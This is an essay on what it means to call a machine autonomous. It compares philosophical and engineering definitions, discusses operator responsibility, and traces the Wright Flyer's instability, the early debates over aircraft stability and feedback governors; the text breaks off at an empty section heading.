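# Can machines be autonomous? The comparison with early aircraft and other hard-to-control technologies, and what it means for operator responsibility

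## What it means to call a machine autonomous

In everyday and engineering usage, an autonomous machine is one that does its job without a person guiding it. The term covers driverless cars, warehouse robots, some weapons and, more recently, software agents, which are programs in which an AI model plans and carries out a long task by itself. Philosophers used the word long before engineers did, and they meant something much more demanding by it. The difference matters in practice because people who call a machine autonomous often go on to doubt whether anyone can fairly be blamed for what it does.

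The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 did things its makers did not intend, as driverless cars sometimes do, yet people call only the cars autonomous. Either the cars have something the aeroplane lacked, or "autonomous" is a flattering name for machines that their makers do not yet fully control or understand.

### Two senses of the word

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), it began as a political term for a city-state's ability to make its own laws and run its own affairs, free of foreign rule. This usage combines freedom from outside control with making one's own law. The two are hard to separate in a city, but a machine can have one without the other.

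Engineers kept the freedom from outside control. Operational autonomy is a machine's capacity to carry out a task without human guidance while it runs. Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, describes this as the general usage in AI and robotics, and adds some history. Assembly-line robots could manage without guidance only because people had carefully prepared everything around them, whereas designers now want driverless cars to cope with streets that nobody has prepared. British legislation uses the operational sense too. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment controls its motion and no person is watching the vehicle or its surroundings in readiness to step in. (Parliament passed the definition well before it took effect: a law firm's note, SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, still listed the provisions as not in force.)

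Philosophers still use "autonomy" to mean making laws for oneself. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant defined it as the property by which the will is "a law to itself". Totschnig interprets Kant's phrase about giving oneself the law, or self-legislation, as deciding by oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. He gives the example of an agent that decides by itself to pursue knowledge or justice. The opposite is heteronomy, being governed by goals or rules that someone else has set.

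Kant's own standard was stricter. If a person refrains from lying because they want to protect their reputation, Kant counts them as heteronomous, since their will follows a rule set by a desire. Much ordinary human conduct fails that standard, so it is a poor test for telling people from machines. Most philosophers now use a looser one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes personal autonomy as acting competently on desires and values that are in some sense one's own. Competence includes rational thought and self-control, and many accounts treat a desire as one's own only if the person can reflect on it and endorse it. The entry also holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, partly because autonomy is connected to moral and legal responsibility. Engineers who adopted the word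 did not mean to imply that connection, but listeners may still infer it.

A driverless car has operational autonomy but completely fails the test of self-legislation. Once a passenger enters an address, the car's software picks the lane and speed, waits for gaps in traffic and finds a way round closed roads without help. But the car's designers fixed its purpose, to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another, and the passenger chose the destination. However much it drives, the car will not reflect on that purpose and adopt another. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) reach the same conclusion about current AI systems in general, arguing that these systems work within pre-programmed objectives and lack critical self-reflection. They leave open whether future systems could pass the test, as does Totschnig, who argues against a majority view that no machine could rationally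 change its own goals.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did, usually by fixed rules in prepared conditions. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital technology, points out that fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control. According to bidt, autonomous systems differ because their tasks are more complex. The task is so varied that no programmer can specify in advance what the machine should do in every situation, and for the same reason even the developers cannot always predict its behaviour.

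Thomas Christian Bächle of HIIG, a Berlin internet-research institute, sorts machines in a similar way in *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023). An automatic system reacts to a simple threshold, an automated one follows detailed rules that people wrote, and an autonomous one extracts patterns from data and adapts to circumstances nobody planned for. *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy* (Pianca and Santucci, 2022) goes further and treats automation and autonomy as distinct concepts, perhaps even opposites. Its example of an automatic machine is a driverless subway train. Like a driverless car, the train has no driver, but it runs through a predetermined sequence and learns nothing.

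The definition of autonomy remains in dispute, partly because standard-setters disagree about whether an autonomous system must be able to change its own goal. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) reserves "autonomy" for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The German engineering academy acatech, quoted by bidt, calls a system autonomous if it reaches a *predetermined* goal by itself, adapting to the situation without detailed programming. The US standards institute NIST likewise refers to goals that human operators have assigned. The same driverless car is therefore autonomous by acatech's definition but only automated by ISO/IEC's. ISO's own definitions also differ, since its draft vocabulary for robots defines autonomy as an "ability to perform intended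 tasks" and requires a robot to have only a degree of it.

A committee could in principle settle that conflict, but the other source of dispute is harder to remove because fixed rules shade gradually into flexible behaviour. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports a complaint by the philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin and Markus Gabriel that engineers confuse autonomy with automaticity. An automaton, as its Greek name suggests, moves by itself, but it follows a program that came from outside, whereas an autonomous being sets its own rules. Spiegel accepts the etymology but doubts that the distinction is sharp, because a learning algorithm works more independently of its programmers than a coffee machine does, and Spiegel sees no absolute boundary between the two.

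The words "while it runs" raise a further difficulty. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* discusses the computer scientist Richard Alterman's argument that machines in practice go through a repeated cycle of running, failing and being repaired by engineers. This differs from the usual picture, in which engineers get a machine ready and it then runs on its own. The machine's competence comes from the whole cycle, and people are present through much of it. Tollon concludes that "autonomous" does not describe how anyone designs these machines. That seems too strong, since a car can still drive across a city with nobody guiding it, whatever work engineers did on it beforehand. But Alterman's cycle does show that a machine can run independently and still depend heavily on people before and after the run.

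### Independent of whom, and in what respect

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is a relation. According to Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Founding Autonomy* (2004), an agent is autonomous from its environment or from other agents with regard to a given goal and a resource it needs for that goal; otherwise, it depends on them. "Is this machine autonomous?" is therefore an incomplete question, much like "Is Lyon to the north?" The complete question is "Is this machine independent of that person in this respect?"

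Three simple objects show how the full form works.

A puppet has no operational autonomy because it depends on the puppeteer for every step of the performance, even though its limbs may swing in ways a clumsy puppeteer did not intend.

A wind-up toy walks across a table independently of its owner until its spring runs down. But it depends on the owner to wind it and on the toymaker for its gait, and it keeps walking into any wall it meets. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, makes the same observation about more elaborate clockwork, such as Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck of 1739. The motion of these machines looked purposeful, but their makers had mostly arranged it in advance, and the machines could not reorganise it when the situation changed.

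A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off in response, even if the occupant is away all day. It does not depend on the occupant for when the boiler fires, but it does for the temperature it holds. The computer scientists Nicholas Jennings and Michael Wooldridge required only that an autonomous agent act without direct intervention by others and control its own actions and internal state. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) reports that they accepted a simple thermostat as meeting this definition, and calls the definition "not entirely satisfactory". The thermostat is less of a problem on the relational view, because it can have a very small degree of autonomy in one respect without being classed with driverless cars, let alone people.

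Castelfranchi also distinguishes executive autonomy, over how to carry out a task, from motivational autonomy, over which goals to have. A driverless car has plenty of executive autonomy but no motivational autonomy. The British statutory test is also relational, perhaps unintentionally. If an attentive safety driver sits ready to take the wheel, the car no longer travels "autonomously", even though its software is unchanged.

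The relational view requires only that speakers be ready to say what a machine is autonomous from and in what respect. Similarly, a grown daughter can be financially independent of her parents while she depends on an employer. Bächle cites the robotics researcher Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who call "autonomous systems" strictly speaking a misnomer because nothing is entirely self-sufficient or self-directed. This goes too far, because the term can be accurate without implying complete independence.

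*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and treats this as a design decision separate from how much the agent can do. By this definition, an agent that has many powerful tools but asks the user before each step is less autonomous than a simple background program that runs unsupervised for weeks.

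### Designer, operator, deployer

If people decide how much a machine does without them, it matters which people make that decision. The designer builds the machine, the deployer decides to put it to use, and the operator runs or supervises it. One person may be all three, as each of the Wright brothers was. With a driverless taxi, the roles are usually split between different people. Engineers at one firm write the software, a fleet company sends the cars out, and an employee in a control room may monitor several cars at once.

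Ferreira instead distinguishes an agent's principal from its owner. A *principal* is someone on whose behalf the agent acts and who can revoke its authority to do so. An *owner* keeps the agent running and can shut it down. Ferreira calls an agent autonomous only when no principal can revoke its authority. A driverless car that takes orders from its owner is therefore "delegated", however well it drives. When an agent is autonomous in Ferreira's sense, its owner is responsible for it, so calling it autonomous does not excuse anyone from responsibility.

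Whether a machine's autonomy should excuse anyone depends on what blame requires. Philosophers usually name two conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have been able to influence the outcome (the control condition) and to foresee it (the knowledge condition). The encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists free choice as a separate requirement, but it fits well enough under control. A motorist whose brakes fail without warning meets neither condition, while one who ignored a grinding noise for a month meets both, having had ample chance to foresee the failure and prevent it.

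Operational autonomy makes both conditions for blame harder to meet, in different ways for each role. An operator may have no time to influence a manoeuvre that the car's software selected half a second ago. A designer may be unable to foresee what a learning system will have learned by next year. The deployer could nearly always have chosen not to use the machine, so bidt suggests that negligence may lie in the decision to market a system without good grounds for thinking it dependable. When a machine does harm and no person meets the conditions for blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

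Tollon gives a reason not to infer such a gap just because a machine is called autonomous. Suppose someone programs a location into a military drone, the drone flies there and strikes without further guidance, and the people there turn out to be civilians. The drone had operational autonomy from take-off, but the mistake was still that of whoever chose the target.

### The comparison argument and its rival

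The comparison with early aircraft suggests an argument about what "autonomous" means and whether calling a machine autonomous excuses its operator, as it seems to.

1. Early machines, above all the first powered aircraft, did things that their designers and operators did not intend. Nobody fully controlled or understood them.
2. Nobody called those machines autonomous for that reason, and nobody excused the people who operated them.
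3. The machines that people now call autonomous differ from those early machines only in degree.
4. A difference in degree justifies neither a new description of the machine nor a new excuse for its operator.
5. So neither the word nor the excuse is warranted today.

People who make the comparison in conversation tend to leave out premise 4, which is not trivial. Differences in degree can matter, as when a neighbour is fined for shouting but would not be for murmuring. Premise 2 contains two historical claims, and the one about excuses needs evidence of how people treated pilots and other operators after accidents. The conclusion also contains two claims, and someone could accept that driverless cars are autonomous and still hold their operators responsible, as Tollon's treatment of the drone suggests.

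The argument is also directed against a particular use of the word "autonomous", in which a machine is autonomous if its makers cannot control or foresee what it does. Bächle observes that the word has become a common label for computer systems that can operate unforeseeably, and Pianca and Santucci list unpredictability among the marks of an autonomous robot. But someone who calls a car autonomous may mean only that it completes its trip without guidance. That claim does not depend on anyone's lack of control, so the argument would need a further step to count against it.

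Defenders of the rival view reject premise 3 because they think machines that learn, or that select their actions in pursuit of a goal, differ in kind from a hard-to-control aeroplane. Bächle writes that growing independence from human control sets AI-related systems apart from past technologies. Pianca and Santucci explain how this independence can arise. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the programmer specifies what earns a reward, and the machine tries out actions until it finds a sequence that earns a lot of it. Nobody chose that sequence, and often nobody could have written it. The Wrights' aeroplane had no goal of its own, so when it pitched against the pilot's wishes, the movement was just a nuisance. But a trained machine that does something its designers never thought of may be doing its assigned task in a better way than they knew, as they hoped it would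 when they built it.

Even those who see a difference in kind disagree about where it begins. Pianca and Santucci place the first level of autonomy at learning how to do an assigned task. They reserve full autonomy for a machine that develops its own final goals, meaning those it pursues for their own sake, and they concede that people have so far supplied those goals. A machine could thus differ in kind because it learns and still fall short of self-legislation. If learning alone is enough for a difference in kind, the pilot of 1903 is a doubtful precedent for the person supervising a trained machine today, but it would take a separate argument to show whether that person deserves more or less leniency than the pilot.

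## The first aeroplanes: control supplied by the pilot

The comparison argument starts from machines that nobody fully controlled or understood. Its main example is the aeroplane that Wilbur and Orville Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The brothers made four flights that day, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. Since then, engineers have tested copies of the aircraft in wind tunnels, modelled it on computers and had test pilots fly it in simulators. They can now describe fairly precisely which of its movements its makers did not intend, how fast those movements happened and what the pilot had to do in response.

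The Flyer was a biplane, and its pilot lay face down on the lower wing. He worked a lever with his left hand to tilt a pair of small horizontal surfaces in front of the wings, which raised or lowered the nose. Engineers call this movement pitch and call a control surface in that position a canard, though the Wrights called theirs the front rudder. The pilot slid his hips sideways in a cradle to twist the wings, which made the aircraft roll, or bank to one side. Wires from the same cradle moved a vertical rudder at the back, which swung the nose left or right.

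### Why the nose would not stay level

An aircraft is inherently stable if it returns to steady flight after a disturbance without action by a pilot or computer. In pitch, this depends on the order of two points along the aircraft's length: the centre of gravity, where the weight balances, and the neutral point, where any extra lift acts when the wings meet the air at a steeper angle.

When a gust raises an aircraft's nose, the steeper angle produces extra lift. If the neutral point lies behind the centre of gravity, the extra lift raises the back of the aircraft and brings the nose down again. If the neutral point lies in front, the extra lift pushes the nose higher still, which steepens the angle and produces yet more lift. A gust that pushes the nose down starts the same process in the other direction.

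The static margin is the distance from the centre of gravity back to the neutral point, as a percentage of the wing's width from front to back. An aircraft with a positive margin corrects itself, while a negative margin makes any error worse. *The Wright Brothers* (Culick, 2003) places the Flyer's centre of gravity about 30% of the way back across the wing and its neutral point close to the front edge. Lawrence and Padfield reconstructed the Wright aircraft in a simulator at the University of Liverpool, and their *Flight Handling Qualities of the Wright Brothers 1905 Flyer III* uses an average margin of −24%. *Reflections on the Wright Experience* (Kochersberger) gives −17% at cruising angle for a full-size replica. The figures differ partly because the margin changes with the angle at which the wing meets the air, but all are strongly negative.

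The Wrights could not easily have fixed this once they had chosen the layout. A surface in front of the wings moves the neutral point forward, and 94% of the Flyer's weight, including the engine and pilot, sat in or between the wings. Culick estimates that moving the centre of gravity forward to the wing's front edge would have required ballast equal to nearly 40% of the aircraft's weight.

The sign of the static margin gives the direction of the trouble, but a pilot also needs to know how much time there is to react. The usual measure is the time to double, which is how long a disturbance takes to grow to twice its size. If *T* is the time to double and the nose starts out *x₀* degrees from where it should be, then after *t* seconds the error is

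*x* = *x₀* × 2^(*t*/*T*)

For the 1903 Flyer, *T* was about half a second. A nose that was 1 degree too high would be 2 degrees too high after half a second, 4 degrees after one second and 16 degrees after two. The formula holds only for small errors, and the wings would have behaved less simply at 16 degrees, but the brothers were flying a few feet above the sand and would have hit the ground before then. Culick notes that half a second is only slightly longer than an average person's reaction time.

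The aircraft was also unstable sideways. Once banked into a turn, it tended to bank further and tighten the turn, and this error doubled in about two seconds. Pilots at the US Air Force Test Pilot School who flew a simulation of the Flyer found the two instabilities together harder to handle than either alone. A pilot had to concentrate on the nose, and could lose control of the bank while doing so.

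### What the pilot did about it

One equation is enough to show how a person can fly such a machine at all. Let *x* be the error in pitch and *u* the amount by which the pilot moves the canard. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *bu*

The left-hand side is the rate at which the error changes. The number *a* measures how strongly the error increases its own growth rate, and is about 1.4 per second if the error doubles every half second. The number *b* measures how much effect the canard has. If nobody touches the lever, *u* is zero and the error grows without limit.

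Now suppose the pilot watches the nose and moves the canard against the error, further for a large error than for a small one. In symbols, *u* = −*kx*, where *k* is known as the gain. Substituting this gives

d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *bk*)*x*

The error now shrinks whenever *bk* is greater than *a*. For instance, if *bk* is one and a half times *a*, an error that would have doubled every half-second instead halves every second.

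This is feedback, which means measuring the gap between what a system does and what is wanted, and using that gap to correct the system. In the Flyer, the pilot did both the measuring and the correcting. The builders fixed *a* and *b* when they chose the shape of the aircraft and the size of the canard, but *k* existed only while someone was looking at the horizon with a hand on the lever. The canard helped because it sat in the pilot's view, so he could compare its angle with the horizon.

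The equation leaves out the aeroplane's inertia. It treats the canard as setting the speed at which the nose moves, but the canard pushes on a large object that keeps rotating after the push ends. A pilot who corrects strictly in proportion to the error keeps pushing until the nose is level. The nose is still swinging at that point, so it passes level and he has to push it back.

Culick and the control engineer Henry Jex simulated a pilot controlling the Wrights' aircraft. They gave him a gain of 4, meaning he moved the canard 4 degrees for each degree of error. This stopped the nose from pitching ever further up or down, so the aircraft flew, but it bobbed in a poorly damped oscillation of about 6 radians per second, or nearly one cycle every second. According to Culick, the same motion is visible in films of the brothers flying in 1909 and 1910.

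A real pilot also reacts late. Lawrence and Padfield added a delay of 0.2 seconds, a reasonable estimate of the time it takes to see an error and move a hand. In that time an error in the 1903 Flyer grows by about a third. With the delay included, a gain that kept the Wrights' 1905 aircraft stable sent the 1903 aircraft into a growing oscillation. Pilots can compensate by moving the lever before the error has fully developed, but the more they have to anticipate, the harder they have to work.

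A simulation may repeat the mistakes of the people who wrote it, so flights of a close replica are a useful check. Kochersberger describes an instrumented replica that flew in November 2003. He reports about two canard movements per second and calls the workload very high from the moment the nose lifts for take-off. The replica's flight on the centenary, 17 December 2003, was very short.

The end of the original aircraft's fourth and longest flight fits these numbers. Wilbur Wright, the pilot, described it in a statement to the Associated Press in January 1904. After passing over a small hummock of sand, he tried to descend to his intended height but moved the front rudder too far, and the machine turned downward faster than he expected. He reversed the control "a fraction of a second too late", and the aircraft touched the ground. The episode took about a second, long enough for an error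 in pitch to double twice.

Wilbur attributed the landing to "a slight error of judgement" by the aviator, although the aircraft had just done something he did not expect and could not have explained. He treated its quickness as a fact about flying that the pilot had to allow for. One man's remark about his own flight is weak evidence of how people generally judged pilots, but it shows that someone could be surprised by a machine and still regard the mistake as his own.

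### Two years of corrections

In 1904 the brothers moved their experiments to Huffman Prairie, a large meadow near their home in Dayton, Ohio, where they crashed often that year. Their new aircraft was nearly a copy of the old one, and it still pitched up and down in what they called undulations.

The brothers' first remedy made things worse. Wilbur had concluded from their experiments that the centre of gravity was too far forward, so they moved the engine, the water tank and the pilot towards the rear, which shifted it by 3 inches according to Lawrence and Padfield. In simulation, this shift cuts the time a disturbance takes to double to about 0.3 seconds, which leaves a pilot almost no chance to correct it. Culick writes that one flight revealed the error and a second confirmed it. The brothers undid the change and then fixed up to 70 pounds of ballast to the front of the aircraft.

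Lawrence and Padfield find it hard to explain how such careful experimenters made the mistake. Culick is more forgiving, because the rule that would have prevented it did not yet exist in usable form. That same year, two British researchers, G. H. Bryan and W. E. Williams, published the first correct analysis of aircraft stability, but aircraft builders did not know of it. The simple argument about the neutral point came more than thirty years later.

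The next improvement followed a crash in July 1905. Orville's aircraft began to undulate at speed, turned suddenly downward and hit the ground hard enough to throw him out. While repairing it, the brothers enlarged the canard by nearly three-quarters and moved it further forward. By the reasoning above this should have been another mistake, since a larger surface further forward also moves the neutral point forward. Lawrence and Padfield do in fact calculate a worse static margin for the final 1905 aircraft than for the 1903 one, at −29% against −24%. (Deters, Broughton and Selig (2004), who built separate simulations of both aircraft, describe the two margins as similar.)

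Yet the 1905 aircraft was easier to fly. When the nose rises or falls, a large surface far from the centre of gravity has to move through a lot of air, which resists the motion. This resistance, called damping, slows the nose's movement but does not correct a force pushing it the wrong way. It also reduced the oscillation caused by the pilot's own corrections. Estimates of the final aircraft's time to double range from about one second to 2.19 seconds. Lawrence and Padfield calculated the higher figure, and the same method gave 0.41 seconds for the 1903 aircraft. Even on the lower estimate, a 1-degree error would grow to only 4 degrees after two seconds, compared with 16 before.

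Turning remained a problem. Several times in 1904 and 1905 the brothers recorded that they had been "unable to stop turning", and some of these turns brought the aircraft down. On 28 September 1905 the aircraft was tilting and sliding towards a tree when the pilot pointed the nose down, and the controls promptly began to work again. Wilbur worked out that an aircraft in a turn has to support more than its own weight, and that theirs had so little spare power that it slowed down until the inner wing could no longer lift properly. Lowering the nose restored the speed. He wrote that the remedy lay in "more skillful operation of the machine and not in a different construction".

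A week later he flew about 38 kilometres in 38 minutes and landed only because he had run out of fuel. The brothers now believed they had a practical aeroplane, though it was still unstable in pitch and still tended to tighten its own turns. Lawrence and Padfield had two test pilots fly the 1903 and 1905 aircraft in the simulator and rate them from 1 (best) to 10. The 1903 Flyer scored worse than 8 for take-off and steep turns. The 1905 aircraft did better on almost every task but never scored better than 4, because the pilot had to concentrate constantly on keeping it level.

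The 1905 aircraft was practical partly because of its structure and partly because of the Wrights' skill as pilots. They had learned quickly. Culick estimates that between them they had spent less than six hours in gliders and less than six under power. Few other people had any such practice. Abzug and Larrabee, in *Early Developments in Stability and Control*, describe the 1903 Flyer as almost unmanageable by anyone except the brothers, who had trained themselves on their 1902 glider.

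That became awkward once the Wrights had aircraft to sell. European designers were putting the horizontal surface at the back, where it helps stability, and their aeroplanes were gaining a reputation as safer and easier to learn on. In 1910, perhaps at a German customer's suggestion, the Wrights added a fixed rear tail, and within a year they had removed the canard. Papachristodoulou and Culick (2003), in *Flight Mechanics of the Wright Aircraft 1903-1912*, find that the brothers had no stable design before this. Their 1909 model was less stable than the 1903 Flyer, though easier to fly.

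### What the Wrights intended

The claim that the Wrights made their aircraft unstable on purpose is largely right for sideways motion but appears to be wrong for pitch. The usual explanation is that, as bicycle sellers, they knew a rider easily balances a machine that would fall over by itself.

The sideways instability came mainly from the wings, which drooped towards the tips. Earlier designers had angled the wings upward, so that a tilted aircraft would right itself. The Wrights found in 1902 that this was a nuisance when gliding close to a hillside, because a side gust could drop the uphill wing onto the slope. They rigged the wings to droop instead and accepted that the pilot would have to keep them level. However, they had not yet flown a proper turn, so they discovered only later how the droop affected turning, which was one of its main effects.

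The Wrights did not choose the instability in pitch. Wilbur put the control surface in front because he thought it would give him better control. He was thinking of Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, who had died in 1896 after losing control of a glider with its tail at the back. It was also reassuring to be able to see the surface. Culick finds no evidence that the brothers intended the instability, and Papachristodoulou and Culick call it an "unwitting byproduct". None of the early builders had written down the equation for the forces that rotate an aircraft in pitch, and without it nobody could say clearly what made an aircraft stable.

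The first premise of the comparison argument conflates control with understanding, and the Wrights' experience is a reason to separate them. By October 1905 Wilbur could fly for over half an hour, though he could not explain why the aircraft's nose kept wandering. He needed only to correct it hard enough and soon enough, which practice had taught him to do without knowing the value of *a*. A person can therefore control a machine that nobody understands, at least if it responds to the controls and there is enough time to correct it.

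The Flyer's nose rose because its centre of gravity was behind the neutral point. This fully explains the motion, so it would add nothing to say that the Flyer governed itself where its designers did not. The Flyer did not even have operational autonomy, because it needed guidance about twice a second in flight. A machine is therefore not autonomous in either sense just because its designers do not fully control it, though it might be autonomous for some other reason.

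### Chauffeurs and airmen

The Wrights had shown that a pilot could fly an unstable aeroplane, but the aviation profession took about thirty years to decide whether pilots should have to. Walter Vincenti, an engineer and historian, traced the dispute in *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable*, published in Invention & Technology. As a student in the late 1930s, he was taught that a properly designed aeroplane must be stable, which his teachers treated as too obvious to discuss.

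The historian Charles Gibbs-Smith called the two original camps chauffeurs and airmen. The chauffeurs, most of them European, pictured the aeroplane as a winged car that would keep itself stable while someone steered. They had worked largely with unmanned models, which have to be stable to fly at all, and they assumed that a piloted aeroplane would have to be stable too. As Abzug and Larrabee describe the common view, the aeroplane would hold its course until the pilot decided what to do next and steered it. The American scientist Samuel Langley had a quarter-size model that flew stably by itself, but his full-size version broke up twice at launch.

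The airmen, above all Lilienthal and the Wrights, wanted a machine that responded to the pilot's controls. They saw, or at least sensed, that this responsiveness conflicts with stability. An aircraft that resists gusts also resists its pilot's attempts to turn it. Vincenti compares stability to the training wheels on a child's bicycle, which keep it upright but make it so clumsy that parents soon take them off.

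Neither camp could settle the matter by argument, because how much stability a pilot needs depends on what pilots can do, and in 1903 there were hardly any pilots. Theory was of limited help. In 1911 Bryan published a full mathematical account of how an aeroplane moves after a disturbance, and engineers still use essentially the same equations. But Abzug and Larrabee note that his equations for small disturbances had no terms for the controls, so they described what an aeroplane would do if nobody touched the controls, which was the question that concerned the chauffeurs. The equations were also too difficult for most designers of the time.

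Bryan's work led to wind-tunnel tests, in Britain from 1912 and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1915. The tests could show whether a design was stable, but not whether stability was desirable. Two British researchers reported a general view that an aeroplane should be "stable, but not too stable". Jerome Hunsaker, at MIT, was more doubtful. He wrote in 1916 that experienced flyers were almost universally prejudiced against stable aeroplanes, which they found violent in gusty air, and that the prejudice seemed rational.

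The extensive flying of the First World War did not settle how stable an aeroplane should be. Thousands of pilots learned to fly in the American Curtiss JN-4, or "Jenny", which was unstable both in pitch and sideways. The Sopwith Camel, a successful British fighter, was unstable in the same ways. Brian Lecomber, who tested a restored Camel in 1978, thought it felt horribly wrong at first but proved more different than difficult. These aircraft are good evidence that useful flight does not require inherent stability.

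The Camel's record is worse than Lecomber's opinion of it suggests, though. Abzug and Larrabee report that it killed many student pilots. Its main fuel tank was behind the pilot, so with full tanks the centre of gravity was far back and the aircraft was unstable in pitch just after take-off. It stalled unless the pilot gave it constant attention, and because its tail was too small, a stall turned straight into a spin. Unlike the students, Lecomber was already an experienced pilot when he first flew it. A rival British fighter, the S.E.5, was stable and still handled extremely well, so designers did not always have to give up much control to get stability.

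In 1921 Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen reported on two years of flight tests for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aviation research body. In NACA's *Control in Circling Flight*, they concluded that a pilot generally "does not know a stable from an unstable machine" and was equally happy with either if the controls were light. Norton and Allen thought that beginners learned just as quickly on an unstable aeroplane, although people who did not fly imagined it as a kind of tightrope.

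Norton and Allen's finding is compatible with the exhausting Flyer because instability comes in degrees. If an error takes many seconds to double, the pilot can correct it with small movements that soon become habit, as a cyclist's do. The Flyer's errors doubled in half a second, which a pilot was bound to notice. The finding is also about what pilots noticed, and a pilot who was unaware of correcting the aircraft was still correcting it. Norton and Allen accepted that a stable machine would be less tiring on a long flight, and that a pilot could bring it down safely even if a control wire broke.

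Designers could not yet reliably produce the handling they wanted. According to NACA's *Practical Stability and Controllability of Airplanes*, the few aircraft with excellent control in pitch were often copies of earlier successes or "simply accidents". It is therefore often impossible to tell whether the designer of an unstable aeroplane from this period meant it to be unstable.

After the mid-1920s, the doubters stopped questioning the need for stability. In 1935 Kelly Johnson, later one of America's best-known aircraft designers, wrote that the reasons for it were "more or less obvious". He pointed to changes in the pilot's job. Flights were longer, which made constant correction more tiring, and landing speeds were higher. Pilots were also flying through cloud on instruments and had to take their hands off the controls to operate radios. Johnson thought it a great comfort that a pilot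 who let go in such conditions could rely on the aircraft to stay on course. Vincenti concludes that the need for stability was a judgement about what suits pilots, rather than a fact about aeroplanes themselves. Designers revised that judgement for fighters once computers could make the corrections.

This history runs against the idea that a machine is autonomous when its makers cannot control it. Later aircraft had more operational autonomy *because* their designers had more control over how they behaved. The Flyer of 1903 was the aeroplane its makers understood least, and it was also the one that most needed a pilot. As designers learned what made aircraft stable, they built ones that could be left alone for longer. In Castelfranchi's relational terms, an airliner of 1935 was independent of its pilot for keeping its wings and nose level, at least for a while, whereas the Flyer was not.

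### Where the comparison is weak

Someone who thinks today's machines differ in kind from early aircraft can accept all of this and reply that the Flyer is too easy a case, because it had no goal. A gust could send its nose pitching further and further up or down, but neither movement was a means of reaching a destination. A driverless car on a street its programmers never considered is still heading for the address it was given. It may also be a mistake to call that autonomy, but the Wrights' aeroplane doesn't show that it is.

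The Flyer also surprised its pilots in ways that a better theory could have predicted. The aircraft did not change with experience, so the same gust at the same speed would have disturbed it in the same way in October as in June, unless the brothers had altered it in between. A century later, engineers with the right equations and good measurements could predict its behaviour. A machine that changes itself while in use might not become predictable in this way.

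The Wrights designed, built and flew their own aircraft. When they put weight in the wrong place, they found out within seconds in the air and could move it back the same week. Nobody had to ask whether the designer had warned the pilot. That changed when other people began to fly Wright aircraft. At the Rheims air meeting of August 1909, three pilots took turns flying them while the brothers stayed away. Major B. Baden-Powell, who was watching, thought the Wright machine "distinctly unsteady and continually pitching", which had not been his impression when Wilbur flew. He wrote that much seemed to depend on the pilot. If one of the three had crashed, it would have been hard to say how much of the fault lay in the Wrights' aircraft and how much in the pilot's skill.

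## Machines that correct themselves: governors, autopilots and fly-by-wire

The Wrights' aeroplane stayed level only while a pilot watched the horizon and kept moving the canard. Other machines already had devices that measured the error and corrected it without a person. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces the idea back to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. His water clock needed a steady flow, so the water in the vessel that fed it had to stay at a constant level. He used a float and valve, much like those in a modern toilet cistern. When the water dropped, the float dropped with it and opened the valve, and the incoming water lifted the float until the valve shut.

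A cistern has some operational autonomy, since nobody has to refill it by hand. More than two thousand years later, engineers used feedback devices to hold aeroplanes level, and eventually to fly aeroplanes that no pilot could have held level unaided.

### Watt's governor

Early steam engines sped up when the boiler pressure rose and slowed down when the load increased, so an attendant had to keep adjusting the steam valve. In 1788 James Watt automated these adjustments with a pair of metal balls hung on hinged arms from a vertical shaft that the engine turned. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and the arms partly closed the valve, which slowed the engine. When it ran too slowly, gravity pulled the balls back in and the valve opened.

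In terms of the Flyer equation, the governor's balls measure the error and the linkage to the valve supplies the gain, so the correction no longer depends on anyone paying attention.

The governor responded in the same way whatever had disturbed the engine. If a stoker overfed the fire or a mill hand disconnected a machine, the engine sped up and the balls rose. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, relied on the same property in 1927. He needed telephone amplifiers that could sit on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years without maintenance while their vacuum tubes aged. He built them with far more amplification than the cable required and used feedback to remove the excess, so the ageing hardly affected the signal.

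The research institute bidt reserves the word "autonomous" for machines whose tasks vary too much for anyone to specify the right action in advance. Machines that use feedback already partly fit that description. Watt, for example, did not have to list the possible disturbances to his engine, provided that each one changed its speed.

However, his device did not quite hold the engine to one speed, as Maxwell, in *On Governors*, pointed out in 1868. The valve stays partly closed only while the balls stay further out, and they stay further out only if the engine keeps running faster than before. For a simple regulator that corrects in proportion to the error, Maxwell found that the machine settles at

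speed = *V* + (*P* − *R*)/*F*

Here *V* is the speed the builder wants, *P* is the driving power, *R* is the resistance and *F* is the strength of the correction. Doubling *F* halves the remaining error but never removes it. Maxwell agreed with the engineer C. W. Siemens that a regulator of this kind should be called a "moderator". He kept "governor" for one that keeps increasing the resistance while the machine runs too fast. It stops adjusting only when the error is zero, so it brings the machine back to exactly *V*.

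### When a governor settles

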